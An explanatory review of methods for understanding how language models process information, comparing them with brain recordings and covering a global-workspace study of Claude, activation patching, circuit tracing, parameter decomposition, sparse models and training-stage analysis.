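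Another comparison concerns attention. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, an early version of the work, proposed that a word's context changes the hippocampal response roughly like this:

response in context ≈ usual response to the word + sum over nearby words of (weight × their usual response)

*Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hippocampus's response to a word reflects the words before it, and that the weights on those earlier words correlate with the attention weights of AI models. The correlation doesn't show that the hippocampus compares queries with keys, as a transformer does, because both systems might simply give more weight to the most informative words in a sentence.

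Some hippocampal cells seem to respond the same way regardless of context. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) examined cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala that responded to a particular person or place. When the same person or place appeared in two different stories, 97 percent of these cells responded the same way to both while the patient was learning the stories, and all of them did during recall. The two findings may be compatible, because this study chose cells for their response to a specific person or place, while the other looked at responses to ordinary words in running speech.

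In a study published in Nature in June 2026, Jing Cai and colleagues examined speaking instead of listening. According to Ji Jingjie's report for the Chinese news site The Paper (2026), they recorded 579 cells in language areas of the cortex in eight patients, who produced nearly 2,000 sentences in natural conversation. Fifty-three of the cells (about 9.2 percent) responded to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Others responded to a word's place in the structure of the sentence. Very few responded to both grammar and meaning. The cells became active up to a second before the person spoke a word, and their activity reflected as many as five earlier words.

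Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* states that human brain cells and large language models process language in similar ways. This claim calls for some caution because Cai's team used language models to label and analyse the sentences, so the models were partly a measurement tool. The team also found that single cells carried different information from the combined electrical signal around them, so a match between a language model and the signal from a large electrode may not hold for the cells beneath it.

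A brain region can also represent words without the person using them. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the hippocampus of patients under general anaesthesia kept predicting the meanings of words, although the patients remembered nothing afterwards. An encoding model can detect information in a brain region, but it can't show what the rest of the brain does with it.

### A shared workspace inside Claude

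Researchers can test how information is used much more directly in a language model than in a brain. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They checked whether Claude's organisation is similar to how the brain is organised according to one theory, but they did not compare Claude with brain recordings.

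Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without access to one another's results. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it, and people can then talk about it, keep it in mind or reason with it. The rest of the brain's processing, such as keeping one's balance or parsing a sentence, happens automatically.

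To look for something similar in Claude, the team started from the ability to put a thought into words. They built the Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to examine single nodes. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. This one gives the effect of a small change in the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* on the final stream at the same position or a later one, *t′*:

J at layer ℓ = average of (∂h at the final layer and position t′ / ∂h at layer ℓ and position t)

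lens reading = softmax( W × norm(J × h) )

*W* is the unembedding matrix and *norm* is the model's final normalisation. The reading is a ranked list of the words that the current activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts to pick out what the model can generally put into words, rather than what happens to affect one answer. If a direction raises the score of "eight" by 1, but only in a single prompt about spiders, its average slope is 0.001. A direction that raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in most prompts keeps nearly all of its slope.

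Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these are typically active at once. The team calls the combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models for five properties of a workspace. Many of the tests swapped one word for another in the model's activations. If the activations measured 3 along the direction for "soccer" and 0.5 along the direction for "rugby", a swap would exchange the two numbers and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

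| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Control on request | Ask it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the lens |
| Internal reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
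| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent | Each answer changes to fit China |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while it reads a Spanish passage | It calls the language French but continues the passage in Spanish |

On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the tests of flexible use, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps.

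The first property is partly built into the method, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also derived representations of concepts without the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. When the concept was an intermediate step in reasoning, swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, although this part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the team stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

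Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), so the model appears to compute the animal first and the number afterwards. This helps address another concern, that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of "8".

### Which layers are involved, and what fails without them

The researchers numbered the layers from 0 to 100, however many the model had. Lens readings were mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contained concepts that lasted across several words and often appeared in neither the input nor the output. In the final layers, they switched to the next token. When the larger model Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first result, 21, reached the top of the lens readings around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 at the end.

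The early noise could be a fault of the lens, so the team also ran a test that didn't use it. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in various proportions and followed the activations through the layers. In the early layers, the activations changed roughly in line with the mixture. From about layer 38, they were close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two as the mixture changed, so the model's processing does seem to change at that depth.

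Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is for by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect internal processing rather than the output itself. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions, judge grammar and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions across the widest band. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

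Within the single task of solving mathematics problems, the damage was much smaller when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps can apparently replace some of what the J-space holds.

Information can also stay outside the J-space until a task requires it. Claude tracks the number of characters in a line to break lines at the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

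However, failing to find a concept with the lens is weaker evidence than a successful swap. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to express. It also worked poorly on small numbers, which Claude may represent in a way that doesn't line up with the number words. The real workspace, if there is one, may be larger than the J-space or begin in earlier layers.

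### Where Claude's workspace differs from the brain's

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. They point out that Claude has no clearly separate processors competing to put information into the workspace, and that it broadcasts information in one pass through its layers, whereas in the theory broadcasting depends on loops between brain regions. They are also unsure whether competition for the J-space resembles ignition, the sudden and complete entry of information into the brain's workspace.

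In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory in its current form, describe further differences.

| | Workspace in the brain, according to the theory | J-space in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What carries it | Cells with long fibres, concentrated in certain regions | Directions spread over ordinary units |
| Capacity | Usually three or four items in working memory | About 25 directions, but only around six unrelated words |
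| Access to the past | Limited, with lasting memories of events | All earlier tokens in the conversation, but no change to the weights afterwards |

The capacity figures are hard to compare because 25 active directions may represent only one topic. After Claude had read a single animal name, the lens already showed many related words. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

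Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible processing. They have an obvious interest in their theory's success, and they exchanged drafts and ideas with Anthropic's team before publication. The exchange also led to new tests that could have contradicted the theory. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The theory predicts this, because holding information over a gap should require the workspace.

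None of these experiments measures whether Claude has subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

### What a match can establish

A good encoding score shows that a model's activations contain information that is also in the brain recording, in a form that a linear formula can extract. It doesn't show that the two systems arrived at the information in the same way. For example, two networks, one for each of the two known algorithms for modular addition, must both represent the correct answer before they give it. A formula fitted from one network to the other could therefore score well at that stage even though they calculated the answer differently.

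A match in timing is evidence that language models and brains process language in the same order. But many systems would have to go through some of the same stages. For example, it is hard for any system to combine the meanings of words before identifying them. The review *Linguistics and human brain* (2026) describes a central, unresolved debate over whether language models compute in a brain-like hierarchy or only produce similar results.

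The workspace experiments are evidence that, in both Claude and the brain, a small part of the system supplies information to many others while routine processing goes on without it. The evidence for Claude is causal, because the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" and the answer changed. Dehaene and Naccache describe such an experiment in the human brain as still "a dream for neuroscientists", so researchers can't yet check whether a person's answer would change in the same way.

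## Which research methods could clarify the picture?

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude and measured the effect on its output. Researchers can make such interventions on an activation, a weight, or the training run itself, depending on the question they want to answer.

### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether a component carries the information that decides an answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and save the activations. They then run the second prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the first prompt, and let the rest of the calculation continue.

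share restored = (patched score − second score) / (first score − second score)

For example, the two prompts could be "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and the score could be how much more strongly the model predicts "Austin" than "Sacramento". The score might be 4 for Dallas and −4 for Oakland. If copying one activation from the Dallas run raises the Oakland score from −4 to 2, the share restored is 6/8, or 75 percent. The prompts differ only in the city, so the effect must come from that difference.

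In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using groups of features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Neither prompt names a state, so this is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

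Testing everything this way is slow. K2-Horizon 32B has 1.7 million nodes, so patching each one separately at every position of a ten-token prompt would take 17 million runs. Automated searches often estimate the effects from gradients instead, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists approximation errors among their weaknesses. For example, when a head gives one token 99.99 percent of its attention, a small change in the match scores has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head completely.

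Patching can also miss components that back one another up, like the six nodes that handle "an". Each result applies only to one pair of prompts, so a component that matters for Dallas and Oakland may do nothing when the question is about rivers.

### Tracing a whole calculation

Patching works best when researchers already have an idea of where to look. Circuit tracing maps all the main steps behind one prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a procedure with four stages:

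1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the outputs of the feed-forward layers from there onwards.
2. Replace the model's feed-forward layers with these features.
3. For the chosen prompt, fix the attention shares and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. Add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
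4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, and keep the connections that matter most for the output.

Fixing the attention and normalisation makes the effects between features simple to add up:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × connection from s to t

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1 to that feature. A "capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.4 to the same feature contributes 1.2. Researchers call a map of these contributions an attribution graph. Even after they discard the weaker connections, the graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

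For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues then checked the route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital.

They also found evidence of planning. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Replacing them with a feature for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

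These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the replacement is inaccurate. In an 18-layer model, even with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 percent of test prompts when error nodes were left out. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80 percent confidence, so ordinary text would include many easier cases. With error nodes and fixed attention, the replacement always matches, but only because the error nodes correct its mistakes, so a matching output is not evidence that the explanation is right.

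Researchers therefore measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important features that comes from other features or from the prompt. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for its best transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score is much lower because small losses compound. If a tenth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, only 59 percent of the influence is still traceable after five steps.

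An earlier method had a similar weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the circuits the method's developers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and that removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

The most serious omission is attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It didn't show that a head had picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention through interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs.

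Graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model confidently answers a question about someone it doesn't know, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

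Unusual prompts are especially hard to trace. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the graph's nodes at those tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source. The tools are at least widely available. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for models with downloadable weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work.

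### Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder is a separate network, and it may calculate things differently from the model it imitates. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

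Each piece measures how far its input points along direction *v* and writes that amount along direction *u*. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. Training favours pieces that are rarely needed and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same whichever combination of unneeded pieces the researchers remove.

The words "whichever combination" matter because removing pieces together can hide their individual effects. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the score, so this method counts both as needed. To enforce the rule, a program searches during training for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Without such a rule, the method could create a separate piece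 for every training text and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without describing how the model works.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered for each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.95, a level the original model had reached after about 11 percent of its training. That is a large setback, although the researchers point out that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a well-known autoencoder caused a similar one.

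One advantage is that the number of pieces the method uses hardly depends on how many the researchers allow. With eight times the capacity, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. The pieces can also span several attention heads, which helps when heads perform a function together.

A weak test can make a circuit seem much smaller than a stricter test does. In one example, the model is given the prompt "< u , v" and assigns the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A simple test found a circuit of only 14 pieces that predicts the bracket, but this circuit failed when the program could select which of the other pieces to remove. The circuit that passed a limited version of this stricter test had 158 pieces.

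Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction so that the model would continue with "o" for a surprised face. The edit worked, which is good evidence that they understood this piece. But they chose the task because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects.

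The decomposition isn't yet as robust as its own rule requires. When the program had 20 attempts to improve its choice of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, the gap between the original and altered predictions was 0.83, measured with the same formula as the gap in word frequencies. After 320 attempts, it was 40. Giving every token the same probability would produce a gap of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of these pieces makes the model far worse than guessing. It isn't clear how robust the decomposition needs to be, since researchers may never want to remove such unusual combinations.

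### Training models that are easier to read

If ordinary models are too tangled to interpret, developers can train models with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

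They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks that each had two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

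The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 parts and 9 connections. One node detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first node's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second node's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

The best evidence of understanding comes from another task, closing nested lists. The model has to count open brackets, but its circuit takes an average over all the tokens so far:

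depth signal ∝ open brackets / tokens

Two open brackets make up 0.2 of 10 tokens but only 0.05 of 40, so a long nested list should look like a flat one to the model. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the complete model made the predicted mistake. Dense models of similar ability did too, although nobody had traced their circuits.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best commercial models and haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

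Researchers have therefore tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both tasks are simple, so it is too early to say whether bridges can explain complex behaviour in a dense model.

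In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can understand a single weight. They removed one weight, collected the tokens where the transformer's predictions changed most, and had an AI model write short programs that describe those tokens. To test a program, they restored the weight only at tokens that matched its description, and then only at tokens that didn't.

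Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the described places reduces the rise to 0.002, the description recovers 80 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.009, the other places account for 10 percent. A description passed if it recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25 percent, and it covered no more than half of the text.

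| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. The figures cover only non-zero weights. Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights have no short description that passes.

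### Changing the training run

The methods described so far study finished models. To learn why a structure formed, researchers can compare checkpoints saved during training and see what appeared first. But a structure that appears before an ability didn't necessarily cause it, since both might depend on something the model learned earlier.

Changing the training run can separate these explanations. One way is to add a term to the loss:

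loss = prediction error + λ × amount of the structure

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one encourages it. If grammar normally improves soon after a certain attention pattern appears, researchers can delay the pattern and see whether the improvement comes later too.

Angelica Chen's team ran an experiment of this kind on syntax in 2024, which Biderman and colleagues describe. The team changed when the syntactic structure formed, which gave stronger evidence that the structure leads to the jump in grammatical ability than any number of checkpoints from an unaltered run could.

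Such an experiment can still mislead if the penalty slows down all learning, because grammar would then improve later for reasons unrelated to syntax. Researchers can check for this by measuring unrelated abilities, or by penalising some other structure equally strongly. They also need to know which structure to alter, so they usually use this method after the others.

Researchers can change the training data instead. In another 2024 study that Biderman and colleagues describe, Qin and colleagues varied the complexity of the training sentences, which determined whether models learned rules based on sentence structure or relied on surface shortcuts. For example, to turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, a model with the structural rule moves the main verb ("Is the boy who is tall happy?"), while a model with a shortcut might move whichever "is" comes first ("Is the boy who tall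 is happy?").

A third option is to use chance differences between models. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that certain attention patterns were associated with particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This is only a correlation, but with hundreds of models it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

### Finding stages that the loss doesn't show

Researchers have to notice a transition before they can alter it, and singular learning theory offers a way to look for transitions without deciding in advance which ability or circuit to measure. The theory is a branch of statistics, developed by Sumio Watanabe, for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

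Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Imagine all the settings of the weights near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains, λ describes how quickly the volume of this region shrinks as ε does. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

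With two weights, *x* and *y*, the possibilities include:

| Loss above the minimum | λ | Shrinkage when ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 100-fold |
| x² (*y* has no effect) | ½ | 10-fold |
| x⁴ (*y* has no effect) | ¼ | 3.2-fold |

A low λ means the weights can vary a lot without harming the model. For example, the input weights of a ReLU node that is never active can change slightly without any effect, so they don't add to λ. In this sense, λ measures how complex the solution is rather than the number of weights.

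The theory predicts that learning balances accuracy against complexity. With *n* training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the values are 569 and 745, so the theory favours the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the values are 5,092 and 4,461, so the theory favours the complex one. The switch can be abrupt, which could explain why training goes through stages.

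*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. Researchers using other methods found the same order. Hoogland and colleagues could distinguish a fifth stage but not determine the main change behind it, so the method can detect a change without identifying it.

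Another reason for caution is that the theory describes an ideal form of statistical learning, not training with Adam on batches of text. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats the theory's predictions as hypotheses to test on real networks. Exact values of λ are also hard to derive, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), so researchers estimate λ by letting the weights move randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. This estimate can go wrong if the weights move far enough to reach other solutions or stay too close to cover the whole region.

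A single number for the whole model doesn't show which part is changing. Refined versions of the coefficient apply to individual attention heads, and researchers have used them to follow how heads specialise. *Patterning* (2026) connects the parts of a model to its data with another measure, called a susceptibility:

susceptibility = change in a measurement on one component / small change in the mix of training data

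An attention head has a high susceptibility to computer code if adding slightly more code to the training data would change the head a great deal. Researchers estimate this change from the same kind of random sampling, so they don't have to train the model again. The estimate applies only to small changes in the data, and researchers would need another training run to see what a large change would do.

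### Controls that a claim should pass

Many methods will find a pattern in almost any network, so a good result needs a baseline for comparison. The easiest baseline is an untrained copy of the model. It is especially important for sparse autoencoders, because they also find plausible features in random networks, a result that Biderman and colleagues credit to a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues. If a method scores nearly as well on the untrained copy as on the trained model, its results are weak evidence about what training did.

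Repeating the training with different random seeds shows which findings result from the training procedure and which are specific to one model. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the attention heads that matter most for telling word senses apart are in different layers in different runs. Claims about the steps of an algorithm are therefore safer than claims about particular heads or nodes.

Testing an explanation on different kinds of input is harder than testing it on more text of the same kind. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that nodes and directions in BERT can appear to represent a simple concept because researchers looked at only a narrow set of texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used new text of the same kind, and even that cut Pythia-70M's share of readable weights from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. A stronger test is to use inputs on which two explanations disagree, such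 as Gao and colleagues' long lists. The model closed the brackets in those lists incorrectly, which it would not have done if it were counting them.

Finally, researchers should test whether a complicated method does better than a simple one. Simple features such as sentence length explained much of the match between language models and brains, and word matching was better than influence functions at finding the sentences that taught a model reflexives. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their graphs and found that a feature's total influence, along all paths, predicted the effect of removing it much better than its activation or its direct connection to the output did.

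### Methods from neuroscience

Several of these techniques resemble older ones from brain research. Keller and Eisenmann describe the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying the brain: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Most of what researchers don't yet understand about language models is the procedure.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. Multi-voxel pattern analysis does much the same with brain scans (a voxel is a small block of tissue in a scan). In both cases, success shows only that the information is present. For example, early in training, Pythia-6.9B had information about plural subjects that it didn't yet use to choose verbs. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can erase it and check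 whether the model's behaviour changes.

Similarity analysis compares two systems without matching their parts. For each system, researchers measure the distance between the responses to every pair of items, then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose the distances for dog and cat, dog and car, and cat and car are 1, 4 and 5 in a model, and 2, 8 and 9 in a brain recording. The correlation is 0.99, so both systems arrange the three words in much the same way. But rotating all the response vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so this method can't show what any single node does.

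Sparse autoencoders, like ablation (the counterpart of a lesion), have roots in brain research. Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper in which Olshausen and Field used the idea to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

These methods are more powerful in a model than in a brain because researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. A patient who has heard a sentence once may respond differently the next time, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt a million times, changing one number each time and restoring the original afterwards. They can also change one signal and leave everything else at that layer as it was, which Francioni and colleagues couldn't do when they inhibited the dendrites of mice. Researchers can also go back to a checkpoint and train the model again with different data, which is impossible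 with a person.

### Automation, access and cost

Most of this work is slow. Gao and colleagues took about a working day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, even though they had picked circuits that looked simple. AI systems now do part of the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group and label the features in attribution graphs, and Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run the experiments on single nodes.

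Automation makes controls more important. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's program wrote 100 candidate descriptions for each weight and kept the best. With that many attempts, some will fit by luck, which helps explain why so many failed on new text. An agent that tries thousands of hypotheses needs fresh data for the final test and should report how many it tried. Biderman and colleagues are concerned that automated research might produce better models without giving people insight into them. That risk is smaller when an agent has to produce something people can check, such as a short program or a prediction about an unseen prompt.

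Access also limits what outsiders can do. They need a model's weights to patch activations or trace circuits, and its checkpoints to look for stages in training. They also need the training data and code to alter a training run and compare it with the original. Outsiders therefore do most of this work on open models such as Pythia, OLMo and K2-Horizon.

The computation needed for training also limits which experiments researchers can repeat. It is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that measure, one run of K2-Horizon 32B takes as much computation as about 16,000 runs of Pythia-160M. Almost no one has the computing power to repeat it with ten random seeds.

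But researchers can sometimes repeat only part of a run. To study the effect of data near the end, they can start from a late checkpoint and rerun the last 1 percent of training with different data, which takes 1 percent of the full run's computation. Early transitions take even less. Running the first 251 steps of K2-Horizon 32B, in which induction heads may already form, takes about as much computation as four full runs of Pythia-160M. Researchers could therefore alter this transition in a large model, with several random seeds, using a modest amount of computation.
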